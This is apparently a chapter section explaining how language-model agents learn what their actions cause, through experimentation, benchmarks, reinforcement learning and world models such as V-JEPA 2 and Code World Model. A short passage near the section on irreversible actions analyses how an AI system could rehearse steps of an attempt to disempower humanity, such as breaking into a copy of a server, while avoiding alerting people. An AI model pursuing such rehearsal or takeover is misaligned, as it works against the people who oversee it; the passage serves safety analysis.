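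Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) report the measurements in a paper with the same title. They first built a toy version of the braking problem. The model's inputs were whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light had been on a moment earlier, and three random numbers. The driver in the training data braked exactly when there was an obstacle. To measure what a network had learned, they compared how likely it was to brake when there was an obstacle but the light had been off with how likely it was to brake when the light had been on but there was no obstacle. Networks with at least one nonlinear layer came close to the correct rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem.

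Yue and colleagues then trained models with between 150 million and 1.2 billion parameters on up to 7,000 hours of human play. Each model received the images on the screen and the player's previous actions. A model could do well while ignoring the images, by predicting that the player would keep doing the same thing. To test whether the models relied on the images, they replaced some of them with others from the same game, kept the actions the same and measured how much the predictions changed, again using the KL divergence. This *causality score* generally rose with the size of the model and the amount of data, except when the dataset was very small, at about 30 million frames.

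These results are compatible with the problem of hidden factors, because the cause of braking is visible in the toy problem. The driver brakes with the light off when an obstacle first appears, and stops braking with the light still on when it disappears. The data therefore separate the two explanations, and the best possible predictor uses the obstacle. A weak model may miss that rule, but more data and a deeper network can help it. In the trader's records, a factor is hidden, and even the best possible predictor has the delusion.

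The causality score is also a rough measure, because it shows that a model's predictions depend on the images but not that they depend on the right things in them. A model that braked whenever a brake light appeared on the screen could score well. Yue and colleagues found that the score kept rising even after models began to overfit, that is, to fit details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

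Better prediction did not always produce better play. The researchers pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on about ten times as much video, using another model to guess which keys the players had pressed. The pretrained model predicted human actions much better than a model of the same size without this training, but evaluators did not significantly prefer its play. Less than 1% of the main dataset came from sessions in which the model played until it got into trouble and a person took over to show what to do next, so the data wasn't purely observation of experts.

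Video games have hidden factors too. The model receives images and sometimes written instructions, but no sound. A player who hears footsteps may turn round and find an enemy, so in the recordings a sudden turn is evidence that an enemy is near. If the model makes the same turn at random, it may then act as if an enemy were near. Training it on more recordings without sound won't correct this, because the players in them could still hear the footsteps.

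## Can a language model with tools learn the effects of its actions by trying them?

The game-playing model can't hear the footsteps, but it can turn round and look. Similarly, a language model connected to tools may be able to learn what an action does by trying it, even if it has read nothing reliable about that action. This is *run-time experimentation*. The agent tries actions during use and uses the results to choose its next action, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed.

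### Acting, reading the result and acting again

Suppose a program crashes when it starts with caching, compression and logging all switched on, and an agent has to find out which of the three settings is to blame. The loop works like this:

1. The language model writes a command that changes a setting and starts the program.
2. Software runs the command and adds the program's response to the model's input.
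3. The model reads the input, which now contains every test so far, and writes the next command.

The agent first switches off compression, and the program still crashes. It then switches compression back on and caching off, and the program runs. When it switches caching on again, the crash returns, so the successful run probably wasn't luck. Finally, the agent switches off the other two settings, and the program still crashes, so caching alone is enough to cause the crash.

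The model's first guess about the cause may be wrong. Perhaps most people who complain about this crash online use compression, because compression is popular on old computers, which crash more often. A model trained on these complaints will treat compression as the likely cause, but a single test will correct the mistake.

The result of that test is interventional evidence, even if the model learned everything else from passive data. The model's choice of command depends only on its input and on the random draw that picks each token. A hidden fault can affect the choice only through results that are already in the input. If h stands for everything in the input so far:

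P(crash | caching off, h) = P(crash | do(caching off), h)

Training affects which tests the model chooses and whether it draws the right conclusions from them. A badly trained model might treat its own choice as evidence about the fault. But no training lets the hidden fault influence the choice directly.

The equation can fail if someone interferes with the loop. An operator who knows the computer well might silently discard any command they expect to cause a crash. The commands that get through will then look safer than unchecked commands would be, because facts that only the operator knows affect both which commands run and what they do.

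In this loop, an unexpected outcome changes what the model writes next, despite Sutton's complaint that such outcomes don't change a language model in use. The weights stay the same, so the agent keeps what it learned only while it has the text recording it. If it starts afresh without notes, it will have to run the tests again.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

An agent needs a strategy for choosing tests and using the results. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a system can learn such a strategy purely by imitating an expert, provided it can run experiments of its own later. Their expert meets an unfamiliar system of variables, sets each variable in turn to see what happens, and then uses the results to reach a goal. A record of the expert's actions looks like this:

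do(X1 = x1), do(X2 = x2), …, do(Xn = xn), then the best actions for the goal

The first part is the same for every system, so a learner can copy it in a system it has never seen and collect the information it needs to work out what affects what. The second part differs from system to system, but the best actions depend on results the learner has also seen. The stock trader's records were misleading because they left out a source she acted on, whereas this expert's discoveries are all in the record.

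To test the argument, the researchers built a task with five variables, A to E. For each episode, they randomly chose which variables affected which others and how strongly. The agent had five steps in which to set variables to 4 or −4 and observe the effects. It then had to make a particular variable as high as possible. The agent was a small neural network that learned to predict an expert's actions and never acted during training. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was either the best variable for raising E or a link in the chain from the best variable to E.

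The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. It could have earned some reward with a simpler rule, such as repeating whichever test had given E its highest value or changing the variable most strongly correlated with E. But its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of the four simple rules the researchers tried.

The agent depended on its own experiments. When the researchers replaced them, in both training and testing, with a period of watching the variables vary naturally, the agent did much worse, even on the kinds of system in its training records. Variety in the records also mattered. The agent handled new systems less well when the training set covered 428 causal diagrams instead of the main set's 1,277, and poorly when it covered 195.

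In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to test each of those five once and ignore the rest, even when the five were a combination that no expert in its records had tested.

In a second task, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, it earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature counted. For three trials, it had a magic wand that could change an object's features. It could, for example, make one object the only square, pick it up and learn from the reward whether shape mattered. In the final trial, it had no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature. An agent trained only by imitation succeeded with new combinations of features and with arrangements harder than any in its training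 records.

For this task, the agent also learned to predict written explanations that accompanied the records, such as a sentence identifying shape as the hidden feature. It learned much less well without them. In another set of records, colour, shape and texture were confounded because the rewarded object was unique in all three, so the agent couldn't tell from the actions and rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape when a different object was unique in each feature.

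Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained four worked examples, each with separate tests of colour, shape and texture and a final choice. The feature that mattered in these examples was always one of the same two, say colour or shape, but in the new game that followed it was the third, texture. Changing texture had never earned a reward in the examples, so the model had to infer that it now did.

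Chinchilla managed this only when the examples included explanations of the test results or written reasoning before the final choice, and most reliably when they included both. The model wrote its own explanations and reasoning in the new game.

This result is narrow. The model picked from short lists of options, and the researchers chose each prompt from ten candidates based on how well it worked on the two familiar features. The examples always showed the same tests in the same order, so the model could copy the experiments and had to generalise only when using the results. In a variation, the expert stopped testing once it had found the right feature. If that feature was always colour or shape, the examples contained no test of texture, and the model did far worse in games where texture mattered.

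The researchers also note that their causal systems were small and had no loops, and that the agents had few possible actions. They expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies, and they note that confounding remains hard even for human scientists. But the experiments weaken the safety argument, because a predictor that lacks a correct model of what an action does may be able to acquire one as soon as it has tools, using a strategy it learned from passive data.

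### Choosing the right tests

Newer models can experiment without worked examples, but many choose poor tests. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 3,802 episodes in which an agent had to name the direct causes of an outcome. A direct cause has some effect on the outcome that doesn't pass through any other variable in the task. The agent had a budget for observing cases or experimenting on them. The budget was large enough for a standard statistical procedure to name exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials.

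The researchers traced each mistake to the first step that went wrong, and 94.5% came from the design of the experiments. Agents failed to test some variables, used too few cases or let other variables change during a test. This figure may understate how often the models would misinterpret evidence, because an agent that never tests a variable has no result to misread. But interpretation seems to be the smaller problem. When the researchers supplied results from well-designed experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the supplied experiments had let other variables change, it was right in 9 of 15, although it could have run better experiments itself.

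A budget 125 times larger raised the rate of exactly right answers from 17% to 78%. The agent stopped overlooking variables, but it still ran a controlled experiment, one that held the other variables fixed, in only 15% of episodes. Limiting how much data an agent could collect at once raised the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the rate of right answers from 21% to 64%.

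Models also differ widely. Three that had never run a controlled experiment began to when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and they scored 87%, 73% and 40%. Three others ran controlled experiments without being told to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one of these and scored 100%, and the other two scored 60% and 53%.

Some of the mistakes in this benchmark wouldn't matter to a planner. If a free-delivery offer raises a shop's sales only by bringing in more visitors, an agent that calls the offer a direct cause of sales is wrong by the benchmark's standard but right that the offer will raise sales. Where causes worked through other variables like this, 44% of the mistakes came from tests that didn't hold those variables fixed. Such a mistake would lead a planner astray only if something interrupted the chain between cause and effect. Effects the agent never tested for, which accounted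 for another 42% of the mistakes, would cause a planner more trouble.

Being able to intervene doesn't always help a model. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) asked agents for a whole causal diagram and allowed them enough interventions, in principle, to determine it. They compared the submitted arrows with the true ones using the F1 score, which falls with every missing or mistaken arrow. A classical algorithm, which infers what it can from correlations and then intervenes to determine the remaining arrows, scored 42.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, while random guessing scored 23.6%. Claude did slightly better, at 36.1%, when it could only observe.

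Deb and colleagues call this a calibration report because they used only eight systems at each level of difficulty and their diagrams had so many arrows that random guesses scored well. The models also had to read tables of raw numbers or rely on a few ready-made statistical tests. An agent that can write and run its own analysis programs might do better. Even without such programs, Claude beat the algorithm at the two levels with the least data.

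### Right predictions, wrong causes and early stops

An agent can predict an outcome well without working out what causes it. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a virtual laboratory where agents study crystals with properties such as temperature and radiation. Hidden equations, different in every episode, determine how the properties affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. In the full version, the agent reads a few earlier measurements and adjusts one crystal. It then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal, which it can't adjust, and submit a causal diagram.

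In systems with six variables, GPT-5.2-high, an OpenAI model at a high reasoning setting, predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes from observation alone, but its diagrams had an F1 score of 0.471, where 1 is perfect. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its F1 score rose to 0.80. The second crystal's other properties were visible, so the agent could predict the frequency from an equation linking it to them, without knowing how the properties affected one another. An agent trying to raise the frequency would need to know this, since changing one property may change others.

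Here a mixture of observations and interventions gave better diagrams than either alone, unlike in Xun's experiment, where the observations pointed the wrong way.

Interventions that someone else had chosen were less useful for finding causes. When the researchers gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of results instead of letting it experiment, the share of its predictions that were correct in four-variable systems rose from 48% to 90%, but its diagrams got worse. The results Liu and colleagues supplied to Claude may have been easier to use because each came from an experiment that held everything else fixed.

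Many failures came from stopping too soon. Yang and colleagues found that in systems with four or five variables, agents left about half of their interventions unused, whether or not they succeeded. Failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own measurements. Having the agent check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised correct predictions from 48% to 60%.

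### A comparison with human adults

People make similar mistakes. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six models a puzzle with four objects and a machine. Some of the objects were "nexioms", an invented word. In some games any nexiom could start the machine, and in others it needed all of them at once. Players tested whatever combinations they liked, then named the nexioms and the rule. These are the shares of games in which they got everything right:

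| Player | Any nexiom is enough | All nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The second rule is harder because one successful test rules out fewer possibilities. If two objects together start the machine, either might have started it alone, so the player also has to test each one separately. The agent with the crashing program ran its last test for a similar reason.

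GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. The researchers say that even strong models generally trail the top humans on the harder rule, but they define top humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

Another group of adults proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests. Under the harder rule, they identified the right objects 12% of the time, compared with 45% for people who just watched another player and 69% for people who saw the results of their own tests. A software agent could be misled in the same way if a tool returned an old result or mixed in another program's output.

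### Asking a model about experiments

An agent that answers questions about imaginary experiments is doing something different from running them. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, offer a theoretical reason why models struggle to infer causes from written lists of correlations. They consider a model that scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of features of the text, where B limits the overall size of the weights and κ the size of the features. If δ measures how dissimilar the right and wrong answers look to the model, their scores can differ by at most:

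B × κ × √(2δ)

As causal diagrams grow, the texts describing a right answer and a nearly right one differ in a smaller share of their words, so δ shrinks and the gap between the scores shrinks with it. The theorem applies to real language models only if their training resembles fitting such a sum with fixed features, which is at best an approximation.

In their remedy, a separate program makes the final decision. The language model proposes several causal diagrams, and the program picks a question to which the diagrams imply different answers, such as whether B would change if someone set A. The model answers, and the program raises the probability of the diagrams that match the answer. If the program treats answers as 90% reliable, the probability of one of two equally likely diagrams rises to 0.90 after one matching answer and 0.99 after a second. This procedure raised the F1 score of the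 language model GLM-5.1 on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2.

But nobody intervenes on anything in this procedure. The model answers every question from the same text, so its answers add no new facts about the system, and further questions won't correct a mistake it makes consistently. The paper's main example compares a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C, with a fork, in which B affects both A and C. The two can produce the same correlations, so no one can tell from the text which is right. In an extended version of the test, the correct answer to every question is "no", so a program that always said "no" would get full marks. The gains on the original test suggest that small questions and outside bookkeeping help a model reason about a text. Those gains aren't evidence that it can learn from real trials, though the same bookkeeping might stop an agent with tools from settling on a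 hypothesis that its own data contradict.

### What unfamiliar names remove

The interactive benchmarks are designed so that an agent can't score well by reciting causal facts from memory. Liu and colleagues named their variables with random strings, and Deb and colleagues used anonymous labels. Yang and colleagues kept familiar names such as temperature but invented new equations for every episode. We therefore can't infer from a low score how the same agent would do with a system it has read about.

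Names help an agent decide what to test first. If exactly one of three settings is causing a fault and the agent has no idea which, it needs 1.67 tests on average, because it needs one test if its first guess is right and two otherwise. If the name "caching" and an error message about memory make caching 80% likely to be the cause, the average falls to 1.2. The reduction is larger when there are hundreds of settings. Names can also do harm if they make the agent so sure of the usual explanation that it doesn't test it.

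None of these studies ran the same task with and without meaningful names, so their results don't show how much the names help. Roy and Parbhoo cite an earlier finding that models trained specifically on Corr2Cause scored well, but their performance collapsed when the variables were renamed. Those variables are only letters, which carry no knowledge of the world, so the models had apparently learned to depend on the wording. Most things on ordinary computer systems have familiar names, so the benchmark scores may well understate an agent's ability to find out what its actions do there.

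### Actions that an agent can't try first

Learning by trial works best when an action is quick, uses few resources, and can be repeated and undone, like restarting a program with a different setting. It becomes harder when any of these conditions is missing.

Small effects take many trials to detect. Liu and colleagues use a standard rule that each of the two groups in an experiment needs about 16σ²/d² cases, where σ² is the variance of the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. To find out whether a new subject line raises the share of people who reply to an email from 10% to 12%, an agent would have to send each version to about 3,900 people. For a difference half as large, it would need about four times as many. Results can also arrive after the agent has finished, too late to guide its next action. For example, a farm adviser that tries a new fertiliser has to wait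 until harvest to see the effect.

Some actions can be repeated but not reversed. An agent can keep sending emails, for example, but it can't take one back. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database can neither repeat the action nor reverse it, so it learns what the deletion does too late to use that knowledge.

For actions like these, the agent has to rely on similar cases. It can delete a copy of the database first, or read reports by people who have deleted theirs. How much it learns depends on whether the similar case works the same way as the real one. In the crystal laboratory, the same equations govern the crystal that the agent can adjust and the one it can't. Even there, GPT-5-mini's share of correct predictions fell from 48% to between 26% and 40% when a hidden disturbance could affect the frequency. Outside a benchmark, there is no guarantee that the two cases work the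 same way. For example, the real database might feed a billing system that the copy isn't connected to.

None of these benchmarks measures how well agents handle irreversible actions, since an agent can always run another test on the same system or on a fresh sample. A failed test uses up only part of its budget. An agent in the real world may not know which of its actions are irreversible, and trying one to find out does damage it can't undo.

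An agent can often practise the parts of a plan that it will have only one chance to carry out. A burglar can practise on a safe of the same make, and an AI system could practise breaking into a copy of a server. The system would find it much harder to test how a particular group of people will react when they first discover an AI system working against them, because a trial run might alert them, and they would then behave differently the next time.

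The safety argument therefore applies only to steps that an agent can't try, rehearse on a close enough copy or learn about from text. An attempt to disempower humanity would probably include some such steps, because nobody has seen such an attempt succeed and a failed one would put people on their guard. Many lesser harms, such as stealing data from a badly protected computer, may not require any.

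## What does training on the results of its own actions add?

An agent that finds out which setting crashes a program loses that knowledge when it loses the text recording its tests. Developers can store such knowledge in the model's weights by training the model on the results of its actions. They can train it to predict what its surroundings will return after each action, or they can score the outcomes and make the actions that led to high scores more likely.

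Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes what each kind of training teaches as a conditional probability. A policy gives the probability of the next action, and a forward model gives the probability of the next observation:

P(next action | history, goal)

P(next observation | history, action)

A transcript of an agent working on a computer contains the agent's commands and the computer's responses. A model acquires a policy by learning to predict the commands and a forward model by learning to predict the responses. Scoring outcomes trains the policy, so it only indirectly teaches the model what an action does.

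### Reinforcing actions that score well

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t (R − μ) × ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

The terms mean the following:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) is its average score with those weights. ∇J(θ) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that average fastest.
- π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the model takes action a_t after the history h_t. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in the weights that makes the action more likely.
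- R is the total reward for the whole attempt, and μ is the average reward for attempts at the same task. Their difference, the advantage, is positive for attempts that went better than usual.
- E is an average over attempts that the model itself makes.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) used a variant of this method to train Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model. The model made eight attempts at each problem. In programming contests and mathematics, a correct attempt scored 1 and an incorrect one −1. If all eight attempts are the same length and two succeed, μ is −0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1.5 and each failure −0.5. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

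The sampling in E is what breaks the link between actions and hidden causes. Suppose a learner in the first town earns 1 for each ice cream sale and decides at random each morning whether to put everyone in shorts. It can't see the weather, so its choice doesn't depend on the sun, and it makes a sale on 45% of days either way. If p is the probability that it imposes shorts:

J(p) = 0.45 × p + 0.45 × (1 − p) = 0.45

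Changing p doesn't change the average score, so on average training doesn't push the learner towards or away from shorts. If someone instead trained the learner on the town's old records, as if it had chosen what people wore, shorts would appear to add 0.56 and training would push p towards 1.

Luck can still mislead the learner for a while. If the learner happens to impose shorts during a sunny week, training will make it more likely to impose them again. This error averages out over many weeks, whereas training on more of the old records would only reinforce the error they lead to.

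The attempts can also come from slightly older versions of the model. Meta's team included such attempts to save time, but discarded any that were more than 100 updates out of date. The older versions couldn't see the hidden causes either, so their actions were still interventions.

### What a score leaves out

This training teaches a model which actions score well in the environments where it practised, but not necessarily why. If the ice cream seller can also hand out vouchers, and vouchers raise the chance of a sale to 0.60, the model will learn to hand them out. It will learn this whether vouchers work because people like a bargain or because people have to walk past the stall to collect one. If the stall then moves, whether vouchers still work may depend on which explanation is right.

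The theorems about competent agents, which make an exception for myopic agents, suggest that training on many long tasks should produce a fuller model of what actions cause than training on a single short one. So the variety of training tasks matters as well as their number.

A score can also reinforce actions that contributed nothing. In the formula, every action in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including the useless ones. Over enough attempts, the useless actions should gain and lose about equally, but that may take a long time. Meta's team found that gibberish could become more common during training, because some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced everything in them. They had to add a filter that rejected attempts containing gibberish.

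Developers sometimes also score things other than results. When Code World Model failed to fix a software bug, Meta's team gave it 0 instead of −1 if its change closely resembled the one human programmers had made. This helped the model learn from hard problems, but this part of the training signal is closer to imitation than to experiment because it rewards resemblance to a known answer.

Code World Model's results suggest that some of what it learned was specific to its training environment. With the tools it had practised with, it fixed 53.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. It fixed 42.1% of the same bugs with only a command line, and between 36.0% and 42.6% with two agent programs written by other groups. The bare command line wasn't new to the model, because the team had removed the extra tools from half of the software tasks in the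 later part of training. Some of the drop may reflect worse tools. The model also learned more than a fixed routine, since it still fixed more than a third of the bugs with unfamiliar tools.

### Training a model to predict the response

Before any reinforcement learning, Meta's team trained Code World Model to predict what computers do. They ran more than 120 million Python functions, recorded the values of the variables before and after each line, and trained the model to predict these values line by line. The team also had two older language models work on software bugs and recorded three million of these sessions. Code World Model learned to predict the commands in the sessions and the computer's responses, although the team left out half of the responses because they were repetitive.

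Code World Model learned from these data passively, but the data still recorded interventions, because the older models had chosen their commands without access to anything hidden in the software.

To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. None had reinforcement learning, but before the bug-fixing test all had further training similar to Code World Model's, which included recordings of an agent fixing bugs. The first column of scores shows how often each model correctly predicted what a short function returns, and the second shows how many SWE-bench Verified bugs it fixed.

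| Data added to ordinary training | Outputs predicted | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Records of code changes on GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and line-by-line traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The model learned a lot from the traces about what lines of code do, but this didn't help it fix bugs. Fixing a bug in a large project involves finding the right file, running tests and reading error messages, which appear in the agent sessions but not in the traces. Training on the sessions raised the score by 3.7 points. However, the model learned from them both what to type and what output to expect, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better imitation or from better prediction of what its actions cause.

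Learning what each line does also didn't automatically let the model draw general conclusions. When Code World Model had to say immediately whether short programs would ever stop running, it was right 37% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. When it could reason first, it scored 94%, but so did Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size.

Language models can also learn from the responses to their own actions without a score. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), an agent explores from points along an expert's demonstration, which lets it reach situations it might not have found alone. It then learns to predict the states that follow its own actions. The expert's earlier choices may reveal things the expert knew, but the agent chooses the action whose result it predicts, so that result is interventional. The agent also learns from written reflections on its poorer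 choices. The method teaches it roughly how its surroundings behave, without a separate simulator.

How developers select the records affects what the model learns about an action's chance of success. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a reproduction of this method in which a model attempts each task four times and training uses the responses from the highest-scoring attempt. Suppose an action works half the time, by luck, and an attempt scores well only if it works. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the four attempts succeeds, so the action will work in about 94% of the selected records. Such records may be good for teaching a policy, but they exaggerate how reliable risky actions are. Meta's team avoided this problem by keeping its agents' sessions whether or not the agents fixed the bug, because it wanted the model to learn how the software responds in general.

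### From watching videos to moving a robot arm

Software is unusually easy for a language model to learn about, because programmers have written so much about it. Video is a better test of how much a pure observer lacks, because it shows things moving but usually doesn't record the actions that moved them. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot data.

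In the first stage, the researchers hid parts of each video and trained the model to predict an internal summary of the missing parts rather than every pixel. The summary could include the path of a moving object and leave out details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. After this stage, the model could help forecast what a person in a kitchen would do next, but its predictions didn't directly account for the effects of actions that an agent might take.

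In the second stage, the researchers froze the part of the model that summarises images and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm on a table, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The 23,000 recordings showed people operating the arm by remote control and included both successes and failures. For each quarter of a second, the predictor received the current image, the position of the robot's hand and the next movement, and learned to predict the summary of the next image.

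The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, can plan. Someone gives it a photograph of the situation they want, and it repeats these steps:

1. Generate many possible movements.
2. Predict the summary of the image that each movement would produce.
3. Compare each prediction with the summary of the goal photograph, and generate new movements similar to the best ones. Do this several times.
4. Carry out the best movement, take a new image and start again.

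The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates robot operators. Octo had learned from more than a million recordings of robots, followed by further training on the whole collection from which the 62 hours came. Each model made 20 attempts at each task:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target | 100% | 100% |
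| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

So 62 hours were enough to turn a video predictor into a planner that worked in a new room, without any reward or practice there, though 62 hours may not be the minimum. The comparison with Octo doesn't show how much the internet video contributed, because the two systems differ in many other ways. Training on more video doesn't guarantee better planning. A third system in the tests, based on the video generator Cosmos, had learned from 20 million hours of video and then from the same collection of robot recordings. It never managed to pick up and place an object, and it took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

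The planner also relied on people for much of the plan. For tasks that involved placing an object, the researchers supplied photographs of the object in the robot's grip, near its destination and in place. The system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one movement ahead, at most about 13 centimetres. Assran and colleagues explain that errors accumulate when the model predicts further ahead, and that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

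The model's predictions about its own movements weren't exact either. In one test, it gave its highest rating to a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction, when the right distance was about 10 centimetres. The system could correct the distance by looking again and moving again. A rough forward model may be good enough where a planner gets immediate feedback and can undo a mistake.

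The researchers calculated each recorded "action" from how far the robot's hand had moved between two images, not from the command the operator sent. If an operator pushed the hand against the table and it didn't move, the data would record no action. The predictor therefore learned what accompanies each movement, not what each command does. This weakness could matter for machines that often don't move as commanded, but the two are nearly the same for an arm that usually does.

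### Practising on invented causal systems

Developers can also produce interventional data without a robot or a real software project, by inventing a world and intervening in it. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as computer programs. The programs grew one variable at a time, up to ten. The researchers ran them to find the right answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

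They used these programs to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The model read a program and tried to answer questions about it, and they then trained it further on only its correct answers. Training began with systems of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight. With the same number of questions, this worked better than training only on easy systems or only on hard ones. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model couldn't answer from general knowledge.

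The researchers then tested it on new programs of the same kind and on programs about medicine, which it hadn't seen in this training:

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before this training | 14.73% | 18.26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after this training | 39.18% | 31.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without this training | 22.48% | 28.90% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.83% | 39.59% |
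| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.73% | 60.88% |

About half of the improvement carried over to medicine. Astorga and colleagues also report gains on medical systems described in ordinary language and on problems written by other researchers. A model trained on programs did better on the ordinary-language versions than one trained on ordinary language, and training on both worked best. But Qwen3-4B, a newer model of about the same size that had none of this practice, beat the trained model on the medical programs. So general improvements in language models can matter as much as special training in causal reasoning.

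The training taught the model to work out consequences from a causal model it was given. Xun's models, by contrast, had to discover what causes what. In *CauSim*, the program specifies every mechanism, so nothing is confounded. Astorga and colleagues caution that the gains don't guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere.

Invented systems also can't correct false beliefs about the real world. If a language model writes a medical program in which bloodletting cures fevers, the computer will correctly calculate that more bloodletting cures more fevers. A model that practises on this program may get better at reasoning and still harm patients. The researchers turned the NIH Stroke Scale, which doctors use to rate the severity of a stroke, into a program. This avoids the problem because the scale is a set of scoring rules that people defined. The researchers used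 the program to produce 8,000 practice questions, and the model did better with these than with a set of 400.

This kind of practice could become easy to produce. A version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters improved about as much from systems it had written itself as from systems written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. If applying a causal model correctly is hard, developers can probably make it easier without running any experiments in the world.

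### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

The policy gradient can reinforce only actions that the model has already tried, so researchers debate whether it teaches language models anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when each model could make many attempts at a problem, the base models caught up and then solved more. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. But *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks led to solutions of some problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it made.

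The number of attempts matters because a model that rarely solves a problem will probably solve it at least once if it tries enough times. If it succeeds on 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 8% for eight attempts and 63% for 100. A test with many attempts therefore counts abilities that a user would almost never see. It may also count lucky guesses, since a model that gives hundreds of numerical answers may get the right one through faulty reasoning.

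The training of Code World Model shows why sharpening is a natural result and how developers can get around the limit. Before reinforcement learning, an earlier version of the model failed every time on 5,700 of the 12,600 software problems in the training set, with at least 32 attempts at each. Training on these problems would have taught it little, because there was rarely a success to reinforce. So Meta's team showed the model the hidden tests that a solution had to pass. About 30% of its attempts then succeeded, which gave training successes to reinforce. Later, the team had the model solve these problems without seeing the tests.

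For the safety argument, it may not matter much whether this training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Training that only made each step of a plan more reliable would still turn an unreliable planner into a fairly reliable one. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, a 20-step plan succeeds 12% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and the model can't correct its mistakes. At 99% per step, the plan succeeds 82% of the time.

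Sharpening can also give a model new knowledge about effects. Suppose a company's ordering system silently drops any order placed after four o'clock, and nobody has written this down. A base model can already place orders at any hour, so placing them in the morning isn't a new ability. But it could learn only from results that morning orders work. The third premise of the safety argument is about this kind of knowledge, so a model that had only been sharpened could still violate it.

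It learns such facts slowly from scores alone, though, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of words. If the system returned an error message that mentioned the deadline, a model trained to predict responses could learn the rule from a few examples.

### How much action data is enough?

The amount of action data needed to turn a predictor into a planner varies. Because of formatting errors, early versions of Code World Model fixed hardly any bugs until Meta's team trained them on correctly formatted recordings of successful bug fixes. The video model needed data linking images to movements before it could choose a movement, but less than 62 hours was enough for simple tabletop tasks. Both models had already learned a great deal about their subjects by observation, and the action data connected this knowledge to actions they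 could take.

The arm's movements have quick and visible effects, which makes them easier to learn from. At four images a second, the robot recordings contain roughly 800,000 examples of a movement and its result. The recordings were also useful in other laboratories, because arms of the same type respond in much the same way. Software has similar advantages. Meta's system could run tens of thousands of pieces of code per second and check the results automatically. Programming, mathematics and games also suit reinforcement learning because a computer can score an attempt at once and start again.

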